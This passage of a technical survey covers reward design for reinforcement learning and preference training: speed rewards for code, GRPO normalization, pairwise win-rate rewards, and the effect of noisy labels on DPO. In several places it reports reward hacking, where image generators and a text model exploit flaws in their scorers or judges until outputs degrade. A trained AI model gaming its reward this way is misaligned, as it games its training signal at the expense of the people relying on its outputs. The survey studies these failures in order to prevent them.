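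Ranking helped more on one of two larger models. For Qwen 2.5 32B, better tests with a correctness reward gave 28.7%, removing the slowest tests and adding a time limit gave 31.2%, and ranking with a top-30% gate gave 39.6%. For CWM 32B, a code model from Meta, the corresponding results were 35.6%, 49.1% and 50.4%. Across the three models, ranking beat the time limit by about 1 to 8 points.

One reason to prefer ranking is that a fixed time limit needs tuning. For the 7B model, a 2-second limit gave 22.1%, compared with 29.4% for a 0.5-second limit. A gate based on human solutions adapts to each problem, so a program can earn the reward even when the best solutions take several seconds.

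The weak results for graded rewards show that ranking alone is not enough. In the percentile version, an incorrect program got −1, while a correct one got between 0 and 1 depending on its rank. Chambon and colleagues think the gate works better because it filters out small timing errors before they can affect training.

Noise is probably not the whole explanation. When they narrowed the range for correct programs from 0–1 to 0.5–1, the share of fast, correct programs fell from 24.3% to 21.4%. Narrowing the range shrinks the timing noise and the real speed differences by the same factor, so noise alone should not account for the drop. But it also makes speed count for less relative to correctness. In their version of GRPO, which does not divide by the spread of rewards in a group, the gate may have helped mainly by making the reward for speed large.

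Making that reward independent of correctness had much worse effects. A model trained only for speed wrote no correct programs. Adding separate rewards for speed and correctness lowered the 7B model's share of correct programs to between 36% and 42%, because fast but wrong code could still receive some reward.

A speed ranking also does not record why one program is faster. The researchers compared the fastest programs from two versions of CWM 32B, one trained with a speed reward and the other trained for correctness alone. The speed-trained version's program was faster on 200 of the 224 problems where the two differed in speed. An AI judge attributed many of these wins to reading and writing data more quickly or to small optimizations within the same method. It found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly with input size in 13% of the pairs it could classify. These proportions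 are rough because the judge had trouble identifying which program was faster, but the reward clearly encouraged ordinary optimizations as well as better algorithms.

### Time limits and win counts in a simulation

Chambon and colleagues also simulated a simpler choice, in which a developer has to decide which of two correct programs is faster. One program was 20% slower on average, though it could still win on some tests. The developer could use either of two rules:

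- **Time limit:** a program passes if its slowest test finishes within the limit, and it beats a program that does not.
- **Win count:** the program that is faster on more of the tests wins.

A time limit can miss a consistent difference. Suppose one program takes 0.4, 0.5 and 1.2 seconds on three tests and another takes 0.3, 0.4 and 1.1. With a limit of 1 second, both programs fail the third test, so they tie under the rule. But the second program is faster on every test, so it leads the win count three to none.

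The simulation included fast problems, with 35 tests that typically took 0.1 seconds, and slow problems, with 122 tests that typically took 2.7 seconds. With proportional noise, the win count had only a modest advantage over the time limit. With fixed noise of about 100 milliseconds on the fast problems, the win count stayed clearly above chance, but the time limit was right only about 55% of the time. That is barely better than guessing, even with the best limit the researchers could find after the fact. Adding tests also helped the win count more on these problems, because errors on individual tests could average out.

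On the slow problems, both rules worked over a much wider range of noise, although the win count was still better. These results overstate how well the rules would work on the researchers' own tests, because the typical simulated test took 2.7 seconds, while the median real speed test took about 0.1 seconds and only 7% took more than 1 second. Many of the real tests were therefore closer in length to those in the fast problems.

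The simulation also does not show that counting wins is better than averaging times. If the fixed noise follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, comparing average times on the fast problems would identify the faster program about 82% of the time, versus about 77% for counting wins, because counting wins ignores the size of each difference. Counting wins is safer when a few measurements include very long stalls, since each stall can make a program lose only one test.

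Results from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems with short tests, support the criticism of time limits drawn from the simulation. With a limit of 0.1 seconds, eight versions of the 7B model all scored between 29.6% and 30.6%, so the limit hardly distinguished them. The researchers then compared the other seven versions with the one trained for correctness on the original tests, using the total running time of each version's typical correct program on each problem. Excluding draws, the seven versions were faster on 57% to 73% of problems. Because this comparison used total times, it supports combining many measurements but not any special advantage of counting wins test by test.

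Time limits did poorly in the simulation, while the 0.5-second limit succeeded in training, because the limits served different purposes. In training, the limit only had to reward faster programs more often across thousands of attempts, whereas in the simulation it had to separate two particular programs, and a single slow test was enough to make a program fail.

### Fast and slow pairs for DPO

Developers can also measure programs' speed before training and turn the results into pairwise labels. For *Code-Optimise*, Gee, Gritta and colleagues (2024) had code models with 1 to 13 billion parameters write 100 solutions to each of several hundred short Python problems. They ran each solution 50 times and calculated the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the running times divided by their average. They accepted the measurement if this was 0.1 or less and otherwise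 tried again, up to 1,000 times. They repeated the procedure five times in separate processes and averaged the results.

For a program that averages 10 milliseconds, this criterion allows a standard deviation of up to 1 millisecond between runs. If the 50 runs are independent, the standard error of the average is then at most about 0.14 milliseconds, or 1.4%. Reinforcement learning rarely allows so many repetitions. Chambon and colleagues' training runs each generated roughly 480,000 programs, with about 120 speed tests per problem, so timing each test 50 times could require billions of program executions per training run. They instead relied on many different tests to average out the noise.

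Gee and colleagues used the times to train models with DPO on pairs of solutions, one fast and one slow, choosing a new pair for each problem at the start of every pass through the data. This reduced running times by up to 6% on problems like those in training and by up to 3% on a different set. These gains are small, partly because the original models already wrote fairly efficient code. On the different set, the effect varied unpredictably with model size, so the evidence for a general improvement is weak.

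Their treatment of unstable measurements could also create wrong labels. The researchers marked a solution as failed if it never met the stability criterion, even when it gave the right answers. A correct program could then appear as the rejected answer in a pair meant to teach correctness. They describe this as unlikely, so the effect was probably small.

Yu (2026), in *SkelDPO*, also ran each program 50 times but excluded programs whose coefficient of variation was 0.01 or higher. For each problem, Yu labeled the five fastest correct programs efficient and the five slowest inefficient. Choosing from opposite ends of the ranking usually avoids near-ties, but if a problem has exactly ten correct programs, the fifth and sixth fastest get opposite labels even when their times are almost equal.

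SkelDPO then makes a second kind of pair from code that programs share. It keeps the code common to all the efficient solutions to a problem and masks the rest, leaving a "skeleton", and does the same for the inefficient solutions. Training on both whole programs and skeletons reportedly improved correctness by 3–6% and a measure of speed by 3–7% over training on whole programs alone. This suggests that showing a model where programs differ adds information to the label, but the comparison does not test whether the stricter timing rule produced better labels.

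A strict stability rule can exclude some of the most useful programs. In one of Yu's examples, a program that removes duplicates from a list takes 3 milliseconds with an efficient method and 27 milliseconds with a slow one. If noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 milliseconds in both cases, the coefficient of variation is about 0.03 for the fast program and 0.004 for the slow one. The rule would exclude the fast program and keep the slow one, although the difference between them is obvious.

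Stable measurements are also not necessarily comparable. If a developer runs program A 50 times on a quiet machine and program B 50 times after another job has started, each set of times may vary by less than 1% and the programs may still be ranked in the wrong order. Alternating runs of A and B makes a slowdown likely to affect both. In their final evaluations, Chambon and colleagues similarly shuffled together the tests for all their models' programs and timed human solutions in the same runs.

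## Reinforcement learning on win rates instead of scores

GRPO judges each output against the others sampled for the same prompt by calculating its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The further an output's advantage is from zero, the more training raises or lowers its probability. If all the rewards are equal, the formula gives 0/0, which *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) defines as zero. The paper also points out that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged.

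Suppose a scorer gives four images 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.804. The mean is 0.8025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0011, so GRPO's advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give the same advantages. Trivial differences in score can therefore produce updates as large as those from real differences in quality. With two outputs, the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the scores tie, so GRPO learns from pairs derived from the scores.

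### Image models trained on win rates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame this amplification for *reward hacking* in training image generators, where a model raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the scorer. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, using eight images per prompt and several automatic scorers. With the scorer HPSv2, the scores kept rising, but the images became badly oversaturated after about 160 steps. With another scorer, UnifiedReward, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style.

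Pref-GRPO instead has an AI judge compare every pair of images in the group. Each image's reward is its win rate, and the rest of GRPO stays the same. The table includes a useful control, in which the researchers derived win rates from UnifiedReward's separate scores.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
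| HPSv2 and CLIP scores, added | 61.81 | 64.85 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates derived from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 |

UniGenBench is the researchers' own test of how well images match their prompts. The model trained on direct comparisons scored 5.84 points higher than the best score-trained model. Its lead was 12.69 points on writing text in images and 12.04 on logical reasoning, but only 0.84 on grammar. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks the test, and its marks matched the majority view of five people on 83% of 400 checks. The gains were smaller on two established tests, at 3.25 points on GenEval and 1.65 on T2I-CompBench.

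The evidence of reward hacking is mainly sample pictures. Four automatic measures of image quality did not detect it, since even the model trained on HPSv2 scores did better than the original model on all four. The model trained on UnifiedReward scores reached 3.14 on UnifiedReward, lower than the 3.26 reached by the model trained on direct comparisons. Reward hacking cannot explain that lower score, because exploiting the scorer's flaws should have raised it.

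### Testing the explanation

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they vary more within a group, which avoids division by a tiny standard deviation. But scores of 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.804 give the same advantages as win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34), although the standard deviation of the win rates is more than 300 times as large. The researchers' derivation treats the update as inversely proportional to the standard deviation, which would be true if the gaps between scores stayed fixed. In a tightly clustered group, however, the gaps are small too. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages average 1 unless every reward is equal, so larger variance before normalization can't account for the gain.

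Win rates can also change the advantages by correcting the order of the images or changing the spacing between them. Suppose four images score 0.30, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82.

| Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −1.73 | −1.34 |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | −0.45 |
| 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 0.82 | 0.62 | 1.34 |

Training on scores favours the three good images about equally, but training on win rates amplifies the small differences between them. It makes the third-best image less likely, although that image scored only 0.02 below the best.

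Win rates also limit the influence of an unusually high score. In a group of eight images, an outlier can have an advantage of up to 2.65 when training uses scores. When training uses win rates, an image that wins every comparison has an advantage of 1.53 if the ranking is clear, and reaches 2.65 only if the other seven tie. An image that exploits a scorer's flaw could be such an outlier, so this limit might slow reward hacking.

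The derived win rates keep the order of UnifiedReward's scores, so the control tests the effect of spacing. These win rates added only 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on UniGenBench and 0.85 of the 3.25 gained on GenEval. The results have no error ranges, so even these small gains are uncertain. But the sample pictures showed much less darkening, which supports the claim that win rates stabilize training.

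Most of the benchmark gain appeared only when training used direct comparisons, which also came from a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think. The researchers did not train a model on that judge's scores for individual images, so the extra 5.14 points could come from seeing two images together, from a better judge, or from both.

Comparisons can also amplify noise. Suppose four images are equally good. A scorer that gave them all 0.80 would cause no update. But if a judge must pick a winner in each of the six comparisons, the images average 1.5 wins each. An image can only win a whole number of times, so the win rates cannot all be equal, and GRPO makes a full-sized update from random differences. The same happens with any even-sized group of equally good outputs.

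Random judgments between equally good images partly cancel over many prompts, so a steady drift toward dark images requires a consistent bias. Win rates can amplify this bias as well as noise. If a judge slightly but reliably prefers darker images, the darkest of several otherwise equal images will have a win rate of 1.

### Leaving out the division

A simpler remedy is to subtract the group mean but not divide by the standard deviation. A variant called *Dr. GRPO* does this (*Noise-corrected GRPO*, 2025) and also removes a division by output length.

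| Rewards | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.801, 0.802, 0.803, 0.804 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.0015, −0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0015 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.5, −0.17, 0.17, 0.5 |

Without the division, tiny score gaps produce tiny updates. Dropping the division helps less with win rates, because the best of four nearly equal outputs may still win every comparison. It does somewhat reduce the effect of random verdicts. In a group of eight, random verdicts produce win rates that are typically about 58% as spread out as those from a clear ranking. The division removes this difference, so an unclear group counts as much as a clear one.

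*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives the statistical reason for not dividing by the spread of the rewards. If each reward is true quality plus noise, and the outputs are nearly equal in quality, most of the spread is noise, and dividing by it enlarges that noise to the size of a normal training signal. In the paper's experiments with a Bradley–Terry-style reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of a language model's answers. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, also found that removing the division made training more stable when rewards were highly concentrated.

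The division also affects pass-or-fail rewards, where noise may not be a problem. If a model solves a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO therefore weights a small improvement in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. Dr. GRPO gives every prompt the same weight.

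Removing the division can cause trouble when the reward has several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small language model to use software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, ordinary GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time, while GRPO without the division never did. Accuracy was similar, at 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it. Leaving out the division is a reasonable choice for one noisy reward, but it isn't a safe default for every reward.

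### The cost of comparing every pair

Comparing every pair in a group of G outputs takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 28 for eight outputs and 45 for ten.

The extra time can be modest if many comparisons run in parallel. For groups of eight images, Wang and colleagues measured 3 seconds per training step for scoring and 7 seconds for pairwise comparisons. For groups of sixteen, the times were 5 and 22 seconds. Comparisons can take more compute when the outputs are long texts, because the judge must process two each time.

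Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, tested cheaper designs on language-model agents that plan trips with map and search tools. All the designs used groups of eight:

- **Reference output:** the judge compares each sampled output with one the model produced without random sampling.
- **Swiss system:** outputs with the same record of wins and losses meet for a fixed number of rounds.
- **Double elimination:** an output leaves the tournament after two losses.
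- **Seeded knockout:** comparisons with a reference output give a rough ranking, which keeps the strongest outputs apart in the early rounds of a knockout tournament.

| Design | Comparisons for eight outputs | Average win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reference output | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

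The last column gives the trained model's win rate against answers from strong commercial models, which was 16.4% before reinforcement learning. With 250 test tasks, each result has a sampling error of roughly 3 points. Given that error, the seeded knockout did about as well as comparing all pairs while using half the comparisons, but the order of the other designs is less certain. For ten outputs, a reference design would need 9 comparisons and a seeded knockout would need 18. *ArenaFlow* (2026) has since reused the seeded knockout to train other agents.

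Comparing every output with the same reference output may not separate two outputs that both beat it easily, though it does give them all the same opponent. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses fewer comparisons by splitting the group into random pairs. Eight outputs form four pairs, and the judge compares each pair in both orders. If the verdicts conflict, training leaves out both outputs. This removes some arbitrary verdicts, but a mediocre output can still earn a high reward if it is paired with a poor one.

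A judge can also score and rank all the responses to a prompt in one request. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to do this according to a written principle such as "prefer concise answers". For eight responses, this takes one request instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, but the judge has to process all eight at once.

### Results on text

Several teams have reported gains from relative rewards on text. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the seeded knockout raised the win rate on travel planning to 41.8%, while GRPO on separate scores left it at 16.4%. When they scored the same outputs repeatedly, the judge's noise was about as large as the differences between outputs. Dividing by the standard deviation would therefore have turned much of that noise into full-sized updates.

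On research tasks, the agent trained with the knockout won 64.3% of comparisons and the score-trained agent won 25.2%. These figures count only completed answers, and the score-trained agent completed 17 of 100. On writing tasks, the knockout-trained agent averaged 80.3 and the score-trained agent 73.6. That evaluation scored answers instead of comparing them, so the knockout-trained agent also did better on a test that didn't match its training format.

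However, some of the improvement may have come from extra information rather than from comparing. The judge in the knockout saw each agent's reasoning and tool use, while the judge that gave separate scores saw only the final answer.

*GOPO* (2026) is closer to the control in the image experiment. It trains language models on the ranks of a reward model's scores instead of the scores themselves. In one test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached higher benchmark scores at earlier checkpoints than it did with GRPO. Changing the spacing of rewards can therefore help on text even when the reward model stays the same.

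Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, compared scores, comparisons of all pairs and repeated knockout tournaments as rewards for writing long research reports. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with eight outputs per prompt and shuffled the outputs before each knockout. Each output earned one point per win, totalled over all the knockouts.

| Training reward | Judge calls per prompt | Score after one pass through the data | Score after two passes |
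|---|---|---|---|
| One overall grade | 8 | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Rubric grades, combined | 8 | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Rubric grades, normalized separately (GDPO) | 8 | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

The untrained model scored 32.1. Comparisons gave better results than either kind of ordinary GRPO scoring, but after two passes GDPO, which uses scores and no comparisons, did as well as comparing all pairs. The best way to use scores may therefore be as good as a simple way to use comparisons.

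The differences between knockout designs are hard to interpret. Three knockouts gave the best result in the table after one pass and the worst of the four after two. Each result came from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues also used the same AI model to judge outputs in training and to evaluate the finished models, so a model that learned that judge's biases could score well.

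Leaving out the division did not consistently help in this experiment. After two passes, Dr. GRPO did better than ordinary GRPO with overall grades (37.4 versus 32.1) but worse with rubric grades (37.5 versus 41.2).

Using two knockouts instead of comparing all pairs halved the number of judge calls, but only cut the first pass of training from 88.6 hours to 62.9. Later rounds of a knockout must wait for earlier ones, while all-pairs comparisons can run at once. The methods that used scores took 11.5 hours on average.

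*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found, in a larger training effort, that comparing each response with a reference response worked better than scoring each response separately. The separate scores occupied only about a quarter of the reward range within a group. For each prompt, the developers kept the reference in the same position in every comparison, so that any position bias would affect the whole group equally. The final model's predicted win rate against another model, GLM 5.2, was 56.5%, and its win rate with human raters was 56.3%.

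Pairwise verdicts did not prevent reward hacking, though. In an early version of the training method, performance peaked and then collapsed as the model exploited its judge. The developers also had to penalize long answers to offset the judge's bias toward them.

### Comparing before training instead of during it

A scorer trained on comparisons, such as the IRPM judge of Song and colleagues, removes the need to compare outputs during reinforcement learning. Training a 7-billion-parameter language model with IRPM's scores raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers, from 47.9% to 54.0%. This accuracy was higher than with RRM, a judge that compares answers. RRM also required 32 comparisons per prompt, while IRPM required eight scores.

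Averaging four IRPM scores per answer raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro to 56.6%, higher than with RM-R1, another judge that compares answers. Because MMLU-Pro has known answers, a bias shared by the training judge and the evaluator cannot explain the accuracy gains. With a single IRPM score per answer, judging took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for RM-R1. Training IRPM took 22 extra hours but saved 61 hours of reinforcement learning.

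Song and colleagues found that one version of their method collapsed when it kept rewarding the judge for widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, saw a similar effect in an image scorer, whose scores moved toward the two ends of the scale. To let the scorer learn from comparisons without exaggerating every small difference, they gave full reward once a score was far enough from the other image's average, so widening the gap further added no reward.

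## Wrong labels: what noise in the comparisons does to the trained model

Reward models, DPO and GRPO on win rates all learn from pairwise labels, and some of those labels are wrong. For derived pairs, the error rate depends on how the noise in the scores compares with the real differences in quality. Suppose that the qualities of the outputs for a prompt follow a normal curve with standard deviation τ (here the spread of quality, not of rater severity). Each score adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. A pair derived from two randomly chosen outputs is then correct with probability:

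P(correct) = 1/2 + arcsin(τ / √(τ² + σ²)) / π

The fraction inside the arcsine is the correlation between the real difference and the difference in scores. The formula gives the chance that these two differences have the same sign.

| Noise in each score | Correct derived pairs |
|---|---|
| One sixth of the spread in quality | 95% |
| One third | 90% |
| Half | 85% |
| Equal to it | 75% |
| Twice | 65% |
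| Three times | 60% |

Averaging nine independent scores for each output would cut the noise to a third and raise the accuracy in the last row from 60% to 75%.

The formula fits a real set of outputs well. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) had a language model summarize Reddit posts and treated a larger reward model's scores as the truth. They added normal noise to the scores until a chosen share of the derived labels was wrong. Noise of 0.70, 1.55, 2.90 and 6.50 points produced error rates of about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. With τ set to 2.1, the formula gives the same percentages.

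### The selection trap

Noise alone can produce a wide gap between the highest and lowest scores for a prompt. Developers often pair those two outputs because a wide gap looks like strong evidence that one is better. If eight outputs are equally good, their highest and lowest scores still differ by about 2.8σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. When σ is half a point, that is 1.4 points on a five-point scale.

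When the outputs do differ, choosing the extremes raises accuracy:

| Spread of quality among eight outputs | Random pair correct | Highest against lowest correct | Average gap in scores | Average real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no right answer | no right answer | 2.8σ | 0 |
| τ = σ/3 | 60% | about 75% | 3.0σ | 0.3σ |
| τ = σ | 75% | about 96% | 4.0σ | 2.0σ |

A gap of 3σ is therefore typical whether the outputs are equal in quality or differ slightly. Even in the second row, only a tenth of the gap reflects a difference in quality.

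A developer can detect the trap by scoring the chosen outputs again and averaging the new gaps over many prompts. If the outputs are equally good, the average will be close to zero. This check requires the new scores to have errors different from the first ones, but an AI judge with randomness turned off may repeat the same errors.

### Random flips, near-tie flips and systematic errors

*Random flips* affect every pair with the same probability, as when a rater sometimes clicks the wrong button. If a share p of careful judges prefers A, and a share ε of labels flips, the share of labels for A becomes:

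p × (1 − ε) + (1 − p) × ε

If careful judges prefer A to B with probability p and a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random, the probability that a label favors A stays above one half whenever p is above one half and ε is below it. With enough labels, the model therefore still scores A above B, but the gap between their scores shrinks. Even if every careful judge prefers A, the fitted gap cannot exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 at 10% flips, 1.4 at 20% and 0.8 at 30%. Large gaps shrink most. With 10% flips, the gap for a 99% preference falls from 4.6 to 2.1, while the gap for a 75% preference falls only from 1.1 to 0.85.

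*Near-tie flips* come from noisy scores and from careful judges facing a hard choice. Each flip does little harm because the two outputs are almost equally good. The Bradley–Terry model already uses the frequency of these flips to estimate the gap between the outputs, so a developer should not count them again as errors to correct.

*Systematic errors* depend on some feature of the outputs, such as length. Suppose a short answer is better by 0.3 units, but judges unknowingly add 0.5 to the longer one. The fitted gap will settle at 0.2 in favour of the longer answer, and more labels from the same judges would only make that wrong estimate more precise.

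In a simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), the true preference was a weighted sum of features, so the researchers could measure both the total error in the fitted weights and the angle between the fitted and true weights. The angle ignores scale and shows only whether the model values the right features in the right proportions. When labels were flipped at random, correcting for the flip rate reduced the relative error from 0.632 to 0.406 but left the angle at 0.383 radians, which means the correction restored the size of the score gaps without improving the direction of the weights.

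When the label flips instead depended on a feature unrelated to quality, none of the tested corrections came close to removing the systematic error. Ordinary training had an angle of 0.591, the best correction reduced it to 0.566, and training on the correct labels gave 0.153.

### Why DPO can overfit a single wrong label

Random label flips average out only if the model pools many labels. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, and a large network can fit individual pairs. DPO's loss on a pair with one label keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards widens. If that label is wrong and nothing else in the data opposes it, DPO keeps widening the gap in favor of the worse response for as long as training lasts.

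The loss also gives surprising labels extra weight. If the model gives the better response an 88% chance of winning, a wrong label produces a gradient about seven times as large as a right one does.

A stronger drift penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the loss has no finite minimum for any β. Gao and colleagues found that raising β generally didn't reduce the harm from noisy labels. Higher rates of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made performance significantly worse.

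In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from preference data in which 40% of the labels were flipped. With DPO, the average reward was 0.93 after 200 training steps but 0.72 after 400. With clean labels, it was 0.99 both times. The model may have learned the majority pattern first and then begun to fit the wrong labels.

### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

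Gao and colleagues also measured how the label error rate affects a trained model on two tasks, summarization and helpful dialogue. They had a 770-million-parameter language model write eight responses to each prompt and paired the responses at random. They then trained the model with DPO on labels with 0% to 50% errors and measured how often its new responses beat those of the starting model.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% errors but made the model worse at 50%, when the labels were random.

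A theoretical result from Chowdhury and colleagues helps explain why the damage accelerates as noise increases. When a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, their corrected version of DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs when every label is correct.

| Flip rate | Labels needed to match one clean label |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |
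| 45% | 100 |

A large dataset can lose a third of its information with little effect on the model, but losing 96% has a much larger effect.

Random flips and near-tie flips did about equal harm at the same error rate, although near-tie flips should do less. The difference may not show up in win rates, which count a tiny improvement as much as a large one. The two kinds of noise also become more alike at high error rates. When 40% of derived labels are wrong, the noise is about three times the spread in quality, so nearly every pair is a near-tie.

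The error rates in this experiment were realistic, but the kinds of error were less so. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences on MT-Bench disagreed with the reference judgments, although some of that disagreement could be a matter of taste. The researchers tested one kind of error at a time and did not include a consistent preference for a particular length or tone. The same reward model defined the correct labels and judged the results.

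Luo and colleagues ran a more recent test with Qwen2.5 1.5B and about 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random and compared each trained model with one trained by DPO on the original labels. DPO's win rate fell from 50.0% with no added flips to 45.9% at 10%, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%. *CompassDPO* (2026) also reports that every method it tested on a safety dataset got worse as random flips increased.

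*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports one of the few experiments in which label flips depend on the content of the pair. It simulates such flips at rates of up to 40% and introduces a method that uses a pair's features to estimate the probability that its label was flipped. The researchers limit the estimate to features related to length, to imitate a developer who knows only part of what causes the flips. Luo and colleagues note that the method's guarantee holds only if its model of the flip probability is correct.

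### Three changes to the loss

Developers can change the DPO loss to account for wrong labels. In the formulas below, *gap* is DPO's predicted reward for the response marked as preferred minus its predicted reward for the other response. L(label) is the ordinary loss, −log σ(gap), and L(reverse) is the loss for the opposite label, −log σ(−gap).

- **Label smoothing:** (1 − ε) × L(label) + ε × L(reverse)
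- **Flip correction:** [(1 − ε) × L(label) − ε × L(reverse)] / (1 − 2ε)
- **Bounded target:** (gap − 1/2)²

*Label smoothing*, also called conservative DPO, assumes that each label has a small probability ε of being wrong. When ε is 10%, a single label can widen the gap only to 2.2.

*Flip correction* is Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO loss. It subtracts some of the opposite label's loss so that the effect of the flips cancels on average. Suppose that A is better in 100 similar pairs and 10 of the labels flip. With the flip rate ε set to 10%, each label contributes 1.125 times its own loss minus 0.125 times the opposite label's loss. Over the 90 right labels and 10 wrong ones, the losses for the label "B is better" cancel, leaving 100 times the loss for "A is better", the same total as with clean labels.

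The *bounded target* comes from identity preference optimization (IPO). Training stops widening the gap once it reaches 1/2, which limits the damage one wrong label can do. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that IPO does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, and describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

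The table shows the best gap under each loss when ε is 10%. The last two columns assume that each pair has many labels and that 10% of them have flipped.

| Loss | One label | 75% of careful judges prefer A | All careful judges prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | no limit | 0.85 | 2.2 |
| Label smoothing | 2.2 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Flip correction | no limit | 1.10 | no limit |
| Bounded target | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

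With clean labels, ordinary DPO would give a gap of 1.10 in the middle column and an unbounded gap in the last. Only flip correction recovers both. Label smoothing further shrinks gaps that the flips have already shrunk, which makes it a poor choice when the model pools labels well and a better one when it tends to memorize them. The bounded target keeps the order but compresses all gaps into a narrow range, so a 99% preference produces almost the same gap as a unanimous one.

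Flip correction has the opposite weakness, because it gives wrong labels more weight than ordinary DPO does. It adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of every pair, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. The added weight is 0.125 at 10% flips and 2 at 40%. The method therefore relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones among similar pairs. If the network can fit each pair separately, the corrected loss can fall without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues' proof avoids this by limiting the size of the model's parameters.

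The correction also needs the right flip rate. In their theory, they assume that the developer knows it, but they suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. In Luo and colleagues' simulation, assuming flips when there were none raised the error from 0.162 to 0.445. Disagreement between annotators is a poor substitute for the flip rate because it includes honest disagreement over near-ties.

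On the film reviews, where the flips were random and the researchers had removed pairs with close scores, flip correction worked very well, with an average reward of 0.99 after 400 steps, compared with 0.83 for the bounded target, 0.82 for label smoothing and 0.72 for DPO. UltraFeedback was harder. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, and includes two newer methods that try to correct individual pairs.

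| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | not tested | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Flip correction | not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Flip correction recovered only part of the lost performance, even though the researchers gave it the exact rate of added flips. Label smoothing did worse than no correction. But *CompassDPO* found that both methods slowed the decline on its safety data, so whether smoothing helps seems to depend on the task and training setup.

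### Correcting individual pairs

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO treat the model's current preference as evidence about each label. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares the model's preference gap on each pair with the recent average. A gap far above the average suggests the label is correct, one far below suggests it is flipped, and one near the average is weak evidence either way. The loss mixes three terms, which reinforce the label, reverse it, and discourage a large gap. Training starts with ordinary DPO, because an untrained model's preferences would be poor evidence.

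RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues' own method, gives each label a reliability weight w:

P(recorded label) = w × P(label matches the model) + (1 − w) × P(label contradicts the model)

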